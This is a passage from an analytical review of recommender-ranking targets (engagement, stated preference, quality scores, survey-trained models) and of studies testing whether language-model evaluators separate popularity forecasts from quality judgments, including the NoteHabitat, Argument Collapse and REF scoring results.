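The audit partly supports engagement ranking. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the ones the ranking chose, even though it was built to predict their behavior, not what they wanted. Engagement and preference diverged on political tweets, where users may reply or linger because they are annoyed. The snapshot probably misses some of the ranking's influence, because users follow accounts that the ranking has shown them and people who tweet learn what does well. Both effects would make the newest tweets resemble the ranked ones. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

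In an exploratory analysis, the researchers built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that the person said they most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's own, but nearly all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Ranking by stated preference could therefore shut out opposing views more than engagement ranking does.

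Each reader had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents among them. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile one, and found much less hostility without more exposure to the reader's own side. That version relies on the researchers' judgment that hostility is bad as well as on readers' preferences.

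### Engagement, quality and retention

The main defence of engagement ranking is that it keeps people coming back. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users mostly chronological feeds for three months, and those users spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed, and they saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, who collected these results, caution that the ordinary feeds also used quality scores and other adjustments, so the differences can't be attributed entirely to engagement forecasts.

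In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Jonathan Stray argues that people who return to a product over months or years are probably getting something out of it. This argument is more persuasive for retention than for time spent. Even in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, where sessions lengthen as users get less from them, users stay away once they expect a visit to leave them worse off. Retention therefore suggests that a feed is better than no feed, but it doesn't show that the feed is as good as it could be.

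The workshop paper defines a quality metric as a score that is the same for every viewer of an item and has a clear good and bad end, such as a professional rating or a spam score. Of the signals in a feed, this is the closest to a merit target. Many participants had found that quality scores and predicted engagement were negatively related, especially for political and health posts. For example, a 2019 analysis at Facebook found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to score as low-quality on the company's internal scale.

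Such correlations can mislead for the same reason as those among published papers, because a feed that demotes poor posts still shows the poor ones that are very engaging. Two comparisons with chronological feeds also point the other way, although in both cases the feed being replaced already penalised low quality. In 2020, chronological feeds raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. Twitter's chronological feed had slightly more abusive tweets than the feed it replaced.

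Cunningham gives a reason to expect that the more clickable a factual claim is, the less likely it is to be true. Honest publishers pick the most clickable headline that is true, while dishonest publishers can pick any headline they can imagine. The most clickable headlines will therefore be false more often than average, and even suspicious readers won't be able to identify all the false ones correctly. This applies less to jokes and pictures, because people can judge most of what matters about them immediately.

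Low-quality content can still drive users away from a platform, but slowly. In 2019 Facebook removed many quality terms from the feed ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee and another co-author, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade people to accept worse figures now for better ones in two years.

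Cunningham works out what a company that cares only about retention should do. Measure engagement e, quality q and an item's effect on retention in standard deviations, and let the correlation with retention be a for engagement and b for quality, and c the correlation between engagement and quality. With normal distributions, the best prediction of the effect on retention is

[(a − cb)·e + (b − ca)·q] / (1 − c²)

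If a = 0.3, b = 0.2 and c = −0.3, the weights are about 0.40 for engagement and 0.32 for quality. They would be 0.3 and 0.2 if engagement and quality were unrelated. Quality should therefore get more weight relative to engagement when the two conflict, because part of what makes a post engaging is then a sign of low quality. This gives a company a reason to measure merit even if it has no interest in merit for its own sake.

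Cunningham separates low-quality material, such as clickbait, from what he calls sensitive material, such as hate speech, nudity and extreme partisanship. Demoting clickbait tends to improve long-run retention, but demoting sensitive posts often reduces it. A company that wants less hate speech may therefore have to accept fewer visits, a limit to the argument that matters for Facebook's test.

### Training on survey answers

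Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already predicted how users would answer surveys about single items and used the predictions in ranking. The method is the same as for predicting clicks, except that the label is a survey answer. The predictions were often poor. One platform put their typical correlation with real answers at about 0.2, compared with the 0.8 assumed for the good forecaster in the earlier model. At the time, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using survey answers in ranking improved retention. Staff at Meta have since published two sets of results.

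In January 2026 Meta described a model for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. In randomly chosen viewing sessions, the company had asked viewers to rate on a five-point scale how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. It converted the ratings to yes or no and compared them with the results of its earlier heuristics for identifying interests. The heuristics had a precision of 48.3 per cent, so fewer than half of the videos they marked as matching a viewer's interests did so according to the viewer.

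How bad this is depends on how many of the videos were true interests. Meta also reports that the heuristics had an accuracy of 59.5 per cent and found 45.4 per cent of the true interests. Together with the precision, these figures imply that about 39 per cent of the videos were true interests, so picking videos at random would have had a precision of about 39 per cent. Answering "no" every time would have been right about 61 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the heuristics were.

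The new model raised precision to 63.2 per cent and accuracy to 71.5 per cent. Its inputs include the main ranking system's existing predictions of what the user will do, so the behavioural records did contain information about people's interests, but the old rules used it poorly. In a test on more than 10 million users, the model increased high survey ratings by 5.4 per cent and also increased total engagement by 5.2 per cent. Meta reports better retention without giving a figure.

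*Retentive Relevance*, a paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and other Meta staff for a 2026 conference, tests which survey question is most useful for predicting whether users will return. The researchers asked separate samples of users of a large, unnamed platform in 18 countries how well a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, or how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each question received between 58,000 and 77,000 answers. The researchers then tried to predict who would come back the next day, first from past behaviour and other records alone and then with a survey answer added.

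The question about returning raised the accuracy of these predictions from 78 to 83 per cent. Neither of the other questions, including the one about interest matching, made a significant difference. Meta's model for Reels uses nearly the same interest-matching question and did improve retention, but that test measured something different. An answer may add little to a forecast of one person's behaviour tomorrow when the forecaster already has 28 days of records, but showing everyone videos that suit them better may still bring people back.

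Bakhshi and colleagues next trained a model to predict the answer for any user and video. If the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed bonus. If it is below 0.38, the video gets a penalty that grows as the chance falls. Videos in between get neither. They set the lower threshold so that about 60 per cent of demotions would be right.

In a 14-day experiment, visits per user rose by 0.03 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.026. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36 per cent and clicks on "not interested" by 2.6 per cent. (The paper calls these percentage points, but a change in visits per user can only be a percentage.) The rise in visits is tiny and barely distinguishable from zero, though small percentages can matter on a very large platform. The drop in complaints is clearer. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks of data can't establish long-term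 value, which is a serious limitation given Facebook's two-year experiment.

### Surveys as another kind of reaction

A survey answer is also a reaction, though a more considered one than a click. People answering the question about returning are forecasting their own behaviour, so someone with a habit they dislike could truthfully answer "very likely". In Cunningham's experience, people answering questions about value often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time", so a model that predicts those answers perfectly would recommend misinformation.

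The wording of the question therefore matters. Workshop participants found that people answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world. Companies test several wordings and keep one that suits their purpose. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers agreed with its other measures of misinformation, while Bakhshi and colleagues favoured the question that best predicted return visits. Users' answers serve as a proxy for the company's own standard of quality in the first case and for its interest in retention in the second.

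Companies now describe their ranking largely in terms of satisfaction. Tubefilter (2021) reported Goodrow as saying that satisfaction was the most important thing for YouTube's recommendations after responsibility. Netflix speaks of long-term satisfaction. Pinterest uses surveys to evaluate new ranking models before launch, according to a commentary by KGI, a policy institute at Georgetown University. In KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025), an expert group convened by the institute recommends designing for long-term user value and rejects the idea that people must choose between today's feeds and chronological ones.

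Stray says nobody has ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015. Iyer agrees that platforms have added quality signals, but says engagement still carries the most weight. Meta's 2026 description is consistent with both claims. In it, the survey model's score is one input among others. The score gives a "modest boost" to videos the model predicts will interest the viewer and demotes those it predicts won't.

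## AI evaluators asked to forecast reaction and to judge quality

Recommender systems learn to predict clicks from records of clicks, and survey answers from past survey answers. With a general language model, a developer can switch between forecasting a reaction and judging quality by rewriting the prompt. This takes much less work than training on new data, but it is useful only if the model gives different answers to the two questions. A few recent studies have asked the same models both questions, or similar ones.

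### Two scores for the same Weibo notes

The most direct comparison comes from NoteHabitat, a benchmark that Fan and colleagues built from three years of user-written corrections, called notes, on Weibo. An evaluator rates each note from 1 to 5 on five aspects of quality and separately predicts its engagement. A 5 for objectivity, for example, requires claims that fit the visible material and are suitably qualified. To forecast engagement, the evaluator reads the note and the post it corrects. It predicts the total both as a logarithm, so that a few notes with thousands of reactions don't dominate the results, and as one of three classes (none, 1 to 9, or 10 and over).

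About 1,800 test notes had both human quality scores and a recorded engagement total, and the two measures were almost uncorrelated (−0.006). The paper's headline correlation of 0.068 seems to cover a larger sample, in which a language model supplied most of the quality scores. An evaluator that was good at both tasks would therefore produce two nearly uncorrelated sets of answers.

Four large models answered zero-shot, following fixed instructions in Chinese. The table compares their answers with the records and with each other. The last row shows results for DeBERTa, a language model with only 320 million parameters, which Fan and colleagues trained separately for each task.

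| Model | Forecasts and real engagement | Quality scores and human scores | Forecasts and the model's own quality scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.333 | 0.211 | 0.316 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.252 | 0.245 | 0.274 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | −0.048 | 0.228 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3.6 | −0.172 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| DeBERTa (trained) | 0.789 | 0.245 | – |

Three of the four large models predicted more engagement for the notes they rated more highly. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models overstate the link between quality and attention. But GPT-6 Astra's quality scores and forecasts overlap only partly. Their correlation is 0.316, which means that the quality scores account for about 10 per cent of the variation in the forecasts.

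Some overlap can also be legitimate, because a forecaster should use anything in the text that predicts the reaction. Suppose a model's forecasts have correlation f with real engagement and already make the best use of its own quality scores. The correlation between its forecasts and those quality scores should then be

c / f

where c is the correlation between its quality scores and real engagement. Dividing by f makes the result larger than c, since forecasts leave out the part of the reaction that nobody could predict. For GPT-6 Astra, f is 0.333, so an overlap of 0.316 would be justified if c were about 0.11. The human scores had no such connection with engagement, but GPT-6 Astra's quality scores agree only weakly with the human ones and might have it. Fan and colleagues don't report c, so its two sets of answers could be more consistent with the facts than the comparison with −0.006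 suggests.

DeepSeek-V4.1 is a clearer case. Its forecasts were practically unrelated to real engagement but had a correlation of 0.229 with its own quality scores. This is what one would expect if the model based its popularity forecasts partly on its impression of quality, and the correlation didn't come from knowledge of what Weibo users respond to.

This kind of mistake slightly helps an editor who wants merit. If GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were related to human quality scores only through the model's own quality scores, their correlation with merit would be about 0.316 × 0.211, or 0.07. Picking the note with the highest forecast out of sixteen would then gain about 0.12 standard deviations of merit, compared with about 0.37 from asking the same model directly about quality, so an editor shouldn't rely on the forecasts to judge merit.

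All four large models also scored the notes' quality lower than the human raters did. GPT-6 Astra was about 1.7 points too low for evidence and 1.6 for objectivity. An equal error on every note wouldn't change the ranking, but it could make a platform with a fixed minimum score reject notes that would pass on the human raters' scores.

### What training adds to a forecast

Fan and colleagues score the three-class forecasts by macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that class that were right with the share of the class's items that it found, and macro-F1 averages the three scores. The best zero-shot model, Gemini, reached 0.390, while the trained DeBERTa reached 0.637. Guessing at random among three classes scores at most about 0.33, so GPT-6 Astra, at 0.309, did no better than guessing.

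GPT-6 Astra still ordered the notes somewhat better than chance, with a correlation of 0.333. Its predictions may have been on the wrong scale, since the text of a note doesn't indicate whether ten reactions is a lot on Weibo. But scale doesn't explain the whole gap with DeBERTa, which had a correlation of 0.789, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

Model size doesn't explain the weak forecasts either. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, improved its correlation with real engagement from 0.279 to 0.621 after training on 20,000 notes with their engagement totals. Even a decision-tree program that used only short sequences of characters reached 0.757. The notes therefore contained plenty of information about how Weibo users would react, which the large models failed to use. The trained models probably learned partly which kinds of notes attract engagement. Accusations and responses from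 the people involved differed greatly from other notes in engagement but hardly at all in quality, and the zero-shot forecasts understated the differences in engagement.

Some of this may come from a trained model learning which kinds of text Weibo tends to display, since engagement totals depend on which notes were displayed and for how long. That would help a developer forecast totals on Weibo, but the forecasts would be less useful on a site that distributes notes differently.

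Training helped much less with judging quality than with predicting engagement. DeBERTa's quality scores agreed with the human raters no better than Gemini's zero-shot scores did. The comparison between the two tasks isn't quite fair, because the engagement labels used in training were real counts, while the quality labels came from another language model and were spot-checked by people. But it does reflect the usual situation of developers, who have far more recorded reactions than careful ratings.

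An earlier study, *Can LLMs Simulate Social Media Engagement?* (2025), found a smaller advantage for training. A trained version of BERT, a small, older model, correctly predicted social media users' actions 57 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the best zero-shot model. The large models mostly predicted that users would quote a post. This bias shrank when the prompt included information about the user and examples of their past behaviour.

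Large models can make good forecasts when they have suitable data. Fan and colleagues also asked whether activity on Weibo Annotations would rise, fall or stay level after changes to the platform's rules. The prompt contained the new rules and up to 90 days of figures. GPT-6 Astra was right on 67 per cent of 40 questions, while twelve people familiar with the platform averaged 50 per cent. The questions covered only five rule changes, so the evidence that the model forecasts better than people is thin. The result does suggest that the poor forecasts for single notes were due to missing audience records rather than a general inability to forecast.

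### Writing for more engagement

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied what models associate with popularity by asking them to write. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, ranked the answers to each question by votes, and divided them into four levels. Comparing only answers to the same question removes the effect of how many people visited it, but not other differences in exposure.

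For 900 questions, they took one real answer from each level. They then had four language models write an answer for each level, from "bottom-ranked" to "highly viral", using their own understanding of what the platform prefers. One of the four, DeepSeek-V3.2, also scored all the answers, including its own, on three dimensions:

- Logic: claims, evidence, explicit reasoning and replies to objections.
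- Affect: emotion and appeals to shared values.
- Expression: readability, rhetorical devices and memorable phrases.

The scores closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 100 questions, with a rank correlation of 0.95 for the total.

The models made their reasoning more explicit when the target engagement level was higher. In DeepSeek-V3.2's answers, the rank correlation between logic and the target level ranged from 0.54 to 0.68 across question types. In real answers, the correlation between logic and votes was between 0.00 and −0.11. Zhang and colleagues call this difference "logic overbinding" and report that real engagement depends more on emotion and expression.

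The evidence is better for expression than for emotion. Expression correlated with votes at about 0.2 for most types of question, while emotion usually correlated at less than 0.1. DeepSeek's "viral" answers had more emotion and livelier expression than its "bottom-ranked" ones, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. The model added more of every quality, including the reasoning that real voters didn't reward.

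This helps explain the transfer test's results. Zhang and colleagues trained a small program on either real or AI-written answers to predict an answer's level from its scores on the three dimensions, then tested it on both kinds. Random guessing would pick the top answer out of four 25 per cent of the time.

| Trained on | Tested on | Rank correlation | Found the top answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
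| AI-written answers | AI-written answers | 0.947 | 90% |
| Real answers | AI-written answers | 0.759 | 80% |
| AI-written answers | Real answers | −0.073 | 25% |

A program trained on real answers relies mainly on expression and affect. It can rank the AI-written answers fairly well because the models also increased those qualities. A program trained on AI-written answers relies mostly on logic, which accounts for about 55 per cent of its decisions, compared with 22 per cent for the other program. It fails on real answers because logic does not help predict their votes. When the models try to write popular answers, they therefore increase the qualities that predict votes, but they emphasise logic most.

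More explicit instructions helped only a little. Describing the platform in the prompt raised DeepSeek's own value for the last correlation in the table from −0.051 to −0.020. Showing the model a real answer from the same question and level raised it to 0.164. An example that close to the target reveals a lot about it, but the contrast fits the Weibo results, where the improvement also came from records of actual reactions.

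A writing test can't fully show what a model would forecast. A person might know that short, funny answers get the most votes and still write long, earnest ones out of habit, and a language model trained to give complete explanations may do the same.

Zhang and colleagues also tried LLM judges on the real answers, which comes closer to a forecasting test. The average correlation between the judges' rankings and votes was −0.127 for ChatGPT, −0.080 for DeepSeek, −0.004 for Llama and 0.182 for Claude. A predictor that used the scores for logic, affect and expression reached 0.359. The paper includes its other prompts but not the judges' prompt, so readers can't tell whether the judges were asked to forecast votes or assess quality. A low correlation would mean they had failed at forecasting, but not necessarily at assessing quality.

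The judges also identified the top answer only 8 to 16 per cent of the time, less often than guessing would. Tied scores probably explain this. Three of the judges had median correlations of 0.258 or −0.258, but rankings of four answers without ties can only produce correlations that are multiples of 0.2. If a judge gave several answers the same score, a strict count of correct first places would make that judge look worse than chance.

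Votes are also only one kind of reaction. In another experiment, 100 university students read pairs of answers without seeing the votes and chose the one they would rather like or endorse. In 60 per cent of the 134 pairs, most of them preferred the AI-written answer, although they nearly always recognised the real answer as the one that looked human. The models' formula for popularity did badly against the record of votes but fairly well with these students. The students compared answers more deliberately than someone scrolling through a site would, so the models' answers may have suited considered reactions better than the reactions the platforms recorded.

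### "Likely" and "should"

Other studies keep the case the same and change the question from what will happen to what ought to happen. Most concern fairness or social rules instead of popularity, but they test whether a model keeps prediction separate from judgment.

Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, wrote 697 scenarios about two people with identical qualifications, one from a historically privileged group and one from a marginalised group. The scenarios cover hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. In one version the model predicts who will get the better outcome, and in the other it recommends who should. Bhargava and colleagues measure separation as the share of scenarios in which the model recommends equal treatment minus the share in which it predicts equal treatment. The score would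 be close to 1 for a model that recommends equal treatment but predicts discrimination, and 0 for one that gives the same answers to both questions.

The six models differed widely:

| Model | Average separation |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.43 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.14 |

In the criminal justice scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended equal treatment every time but predicted it in only 5 per cent of cases. GPT-5.5 predicted equal treatment in at least 89 per cent of scenarios in every field. Its predictions look like statements of how people ought to behave, but the scoring counts a refusal to choose as an equal verdict, so some of them may reflect caution about predicting discrimination. The benchmark measures whether a model's answers change, but it can't test whether the predictions are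 right because it has no record of real outcomes.

GPT-5.5's negative score has a simpler cause. In 255 scenarios, the "should" prompt also included an instruction to select one candidate, which discouraged equal verdicts for that prompt only. Without that instruction, the model's average was 0.02, which still indicates no separation.

Small changes in wording had large effects on some models. In a shorter version of the prompts, removing "should" made almost no difference, because the prompt still called the model the "sole decision maker". Removing "likely" cut GPT-OSS 120B's separation from 0.51 to 0.06, even though the question still began "In the real world". Without an explicit request for a prediction, the model gave equal verdicts much more often. A developer who wants a forecast should therefore ask for one explicitly and check that the answers differ from the model's recommendations.

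### What observers would do and should do

In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) compared six language models' answers to both kinds of question with people's. They described 450 breaches of social rules, such as taking credit for a colleague's work, and asked the models and 871 people what onlookers would do and what they should do. Social scientists call the first kind of expectation a descriptive norm and the second an injunctive norm. The onlookers were close friends and family, acquaintances, or strangers.

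People clearly distinguished what onlookers would do from what they should do. For example, they expected onlookers to gossip but didn't think they should. The models also answered the two questions differently, but they often predicted gossip when asked what onlookers would do and shifted towards confronting the offender when asked what onlookers should do. People favoured restraint in both cases. The models predicted too much punishment under either wording, so changing the question changed their answers without removing this error.

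The models were worse at predicting people's answers about what should happen than about what would happen. For close friends and family, their average F1 was 0.69 for "would" and 0.62 for "should", and for acquaintances it was 0.56 and 0.46. Elsewhere the paper puts the "would" figures at about 0.8 and 0.7, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though its direction is the same. Some of the gap could come from how F1 is calculated. A model that predicts punishment every time gets an F1 of 0.67 if people chose punishment in half of the cases, but 0.57 if they chose it in 40 per cent. If people think onlookers should punish less often than they would, models that overpredict punishment will score lower on "should" even if they handle both questions equally well.

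The human answers to the "would" question are also expectations, since nobody observed real onlookers. Rai and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how harshly others will react. A model that matched the human answers perfectly would be good at forecasting the reactions people expect, which may differ from how onlookers actually react.

### Labels collected with the wrong question

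Changing the question also changes people's answers, and the effect can carry over into evaluators trained on those answers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, made up four simple codes for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments on a forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in the meal code. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or comments and had 20 people label each one under two conditions.

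In the factual condition, people said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a person reported any of the features. In the normative condition, people read the rule and said whether the item broke it. The factual method produced more violations in all four settings, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs.

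The difference remained even when people in the factual condition were told about the setting. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when answering "yes" means accusing someone. Someone might call a dog large when describing a photograph but hesitate to say that its owner has broken the rules.

The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgments of violations. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and found too many violations. Accuracy fell about as much as it would from corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels, or from discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. For the forum comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5 per cent, while switching to a larger model improved it by only 2.1 per cent.

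The experiment bears on the choice of target only by analogy, because neither of these questions is a forecast of reaction, but the analogy is strong. If labels from one question are a poor substitute for labels from a logically equivalent one, developers have even less reason to expect labels for "will readers upvote this?" to work for "is this good?". The result also matters for merit targets, because a rubric that breaks quality into separate features and adds up the answers may not reproduce the judgment that the same people would make of the whole work.

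### What a popularity forecast might contain

These results suggest that an instruction to forecast popularity can return some of the model's idea of quality under another name. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) describes a possible cause. In its experiments, language models' answers shifted away from what was statistically likely and towards an ideal, even for new concepts that appeared only in the prompt. A model with this tendency, asked how many people will like a note, would drift towards how many ought to like it. The models in that study are now old, and nobody has shown that the same tendency explains the Weibo forecasts. (The influence may also run in the other direction, with judgments of quality leaning towards popular views.)

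Familiarity is another possible explanation for some forecasts. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how two versions of the language model OLMo judged the popularity of people, places and other named things. The models' judgments followed how often a name occurred in their training text (the "exposure" of the title) more closely than the number of visits to its Wikipedia page. A model can't have had this exposure to a note written after its training, but if the note mentions a famous person, the forecast may partly reflect how often the model has read about that person.

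A model asked for a forecast can also give nearly the same average answer for every case. In *Judge AI* (2026), GPT received the materials of an appeal and either decided it as a judge or predicted how many of 25 federal judges would affirm the earlier decision. The four versions of the case varied how sympathetic a party was and which outcome the precedent favoured. The model predicted 18 votes to affirm in three versions and 17 in the other. It affirmed at a higher rate when deciding the case itself, so the instruction to predict did change its answers, but its forecasts barely varied between versions. *Judge AI* suggests that the model had learned that judges on a panel influence one another. It may equally have relied on a general idea of how often appeals fail. An evaluator that forecast reactions in this way would be almost useless for choosing between items, even if its average were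 accurate.

A developer can first check whether the forecasts vary, because a model whose forecasts hardly vary is probably outputting an average. The developer can then check whether the forecasts predict reactions any better than the model's own quality scores do. Forecasts that add nothing to those scores don't provide separate information about the audience.

Very few studies change only the instruction, and none discussed here does so while measuring both audience reaction and quality. Fan and colleagues have real engagement and human quality scores, but one of their prompts asks for five ratings and the other for a count. Bhargava and colleagues keep the scenarios the same but have no real outcomes. Fein and colleagues wrote merit and upvote instructions for the same pairs of stories, but chose between the instructions based on agreement with upvotes.

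A cleaner test would be easy to run on the Weibo notes. The same model could rate each note from 1 to 5, once for quality and once for expected popularity, with otherwise identical prompts. Researchers would need to repeat each prompt, because a model's ratings can vary from run to run. If switching from "quality" to "popularity" changed the ranking of the notes no more than repeating the prompt did, the two instructions would be producing the same judgment.

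## Popularity signals inside AI quality scores

An AI judge instructed only to judge quality may still give higher scores to whatever is common, fashionable or well received. Language models learn from text that people chose to write, publish and repeat, and developers usually train them further on raters' preferences. The resulting tendency is a fault only where such work is no better than the rest, which is hard to establish.

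### How much the instructions control

In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025) gave several LLM judges increasingly detailed instructions, from a general request to rate quality, through named criteria, to full rubrics. They also scored texts without a prompt, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the words in a text. If the model gives each word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Detailed instructions improved agreement with human ratings only a little. Perplexity sometimes agreed with the ratings better than the prompted judges did, especially on writing quality.

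Low perplexity means predictable text, so in those cases the predictability of the writing matched people's ratings better than asking a model to judge it. This is partly for a harmless reason, since grammatical errors and clumsy phrases raise perplexity. But a good metaphor can raise it too, and perplexity alone doesn't distinguish a good metaphor from a mistake.

In later tests, instructions sometimes mattered more, depending on the model and on what the developer added. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) edited rubrics for scoring school essays. They added context and three sample essays, and asked about each criterion separately. In one essay task, this raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human raters by 0.05 to 0.11 on all five criteria. The same edits left Llama 3.1's agreement unchanged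 or slightly lower. Across the study, agreement tended to rise with examples and context and fall with more complex criteria.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, offer an explanation for the limits of rubrics. They had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and level of detail. After excluding two judges whose answers depended heavily on the order of the texts, they found that judges who disagreed about the better answer still agreed on 86 per cent of the attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two home-workout plans, although all of them found the same plan more specific and nearly all found the other more insightful. The judges differed mainly in how much each attribute counted. (Agreement was much lower on some important attributes, including 64 per cent on factual accuracy.)

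A rubric usually lists criteria without setting their weights, so a developer can ask for "originality" without controlling how much the judge counts it against conventional polish. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons but fitted new weights to reference labels, which raised average agreement with those labels from 66 to 72 per cent. Many of the labels recorded human or AI preferences, so the new weights may have made the judges better at predicting what people like without making them better at judging merit.

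Agreement among judges does not show that they are judging merit, either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without using human labels made LLM judges agree more with one another but not more with people. Judges trained on similar text could all favor familiar writing, and clearer rubrics might make them do so more consistently.

### Common arguments and unusual ones

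In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested directly for such a taste. They collected 1,039 short essays that *The New York Times* had invited for 195 online debates, and asked five language models to write essays on the same questions. A model then extracted each essay's main argument and compared it with the others in the same debate. About 65 per cent of the human writers' arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3 per cent of the models' arguments when the prompt contained only the question.

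The researchers then tested whether six evaluators preferred essays with shared arguments to essays with unique ones. They used 102 debates in which both kinds appeared among the human essays and also among AI essays written with an instruction to be diverse. In a separate test, they compared human and AI essays that made the same argument. The table shows the percentage of debates in which each evaluator favoured the option in the column heading.

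| Evaluator | Shared argument, human essays | Shared argument, AI essays | AI essay over human essay with the same argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (reward model) | 74.7 | 72.3 | 100.0 |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 67.0 | 66.3 | 100.0 |
| MT-Bench (LLM judge) | 64.3 | 69.4 | 89.3 |
| WildBench (LLM judge) | 70.3 | 64.0 | 89.5 |
| Argument quality (LLM judge) | 62.0 | 63.7 | 96.2 |
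| Creative writing (reward model) | 59.3 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

The argument-quality judge is the closest of the six to a merit target for this kind of essay, because it scores 15 stated dimensions of good argument. It still favoured shared arguments, by about as much as the judge with MT-Bench's general instructions. But with around 100 debates, its 62 per cent has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way, so the preference could be very slight. The creative-writing model, from Fein and colleagues' work on readers' votes, had the weakest preference on human essays, which was not statistically significant. It was trained on short stories, so its scores may reveal little about opinion essays.

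An innocent explanation is that shared arguments are often better. People thinking separately about a question are more likely to hit on the same strong argument than on the same weak one. Suppose five writers answer each question, and half of all essays rest on a strong argument. Each of the other four writers has a 30 per cent chance of making the same argument if it is strong, and a 10 per cent chance if it is weak. About 69 per cent of shared arguments would then be strong, against 27 per cent of unique ones. A judge that recognised strength perfectly, and chose at random between arguments of equal strength, would pick the shared argument 71 per cent of the time. Under these assumptions, a rate of 62 per cent would not be a sign of bias towards shared arguments.

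The explanation is less convincing for the AI essays. Models trained on similar text can converge on an argument because it is common in that text, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the argument is strong. Yet the quality judge favoured shared arguments about equally in both groups. This result fits slightly better with the judge preferring familiar arguments than with it recognising strong ones, but the figures are too imprecise to settle the question.

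"Unique" is also a loose label here. Each debate had about five human writers, and the newspaper's editors probably invited people who would disagree, so an argument that only one of them made may still be familiar to the public. Kim and colleagues point out that they measured the diversity of arguments, not their quality, and that an unusual argument isn't necessarily better. With human ratings of each argument's strength, researchers could compare common and unusual arguments of equal strength.

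Even a slight preference grows under best-of-n selection. If a shared argument had a 62 per cent chance of beating an unusual one in a single comparison, the unusual argument would win 38 per cent of the time. With eight essays of each kind to choose from, and scores that followed bell curves, an essay with an unusual argument would come top only about 31 per cent of the time.

### AI scores, expert scores and citations

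Research papers, unlike the essays, have both expert judgments of quality and citations from other researchers, so the two can be compared. The largest set of expert scores comes from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national research assessment. For the 2021 round, universities submitted some of their best work from 2014 to 2020, and at least two experts scored each item from one to four stars for originality, significance and rigour. The organisers destroyed the individual scores but published the results for each department.

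For *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations* (2025), Thelwall gave ChatGPT-4o the REF's scoring instructions and the titles and abstracts of 107,212 of these articles. The average of ChatGPT's five scores for each article had a correlation of 0.42 with the average REF score of the department that submitted it, compared with 0.22 for citation rates in early 2021, when the experts were assessing the articles. Part of the 0.42 presumably comes from differences between fields, because *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) reports an average correlation within a field of 0.285 for the best of three models.

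Citations track research quality better when they have had longer to accumulate. The published version of the study, *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality* (Thelwall, 2026), found that ChatGPT-4o tracked quality more closely than long-term citation rates in 21 of the 34 fields, with physics the main exception. When scores were averaged by department, ChatGPT-5 mini did better than citations in 31 fields, with correlations as high as 0.905. Averaging cancels many of the errors on single articles, so that figure is weak evidence of how well the model would judge one paper.

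Correlations vary widely between fields. Thelwall (2024), in *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, reported correlations for ChatGPT-4o mini of 0.78 in psychology, 0.08 in philosophy and −0.12 in clinical medicine. That study took up to 200 articles per field from the highest- and lowest-scoring departments. This widened the range of scores, which inflates correlations, as in the ICLR 2025 sample. The correlation for clinical medicine was positive in a later study that included all the articles.

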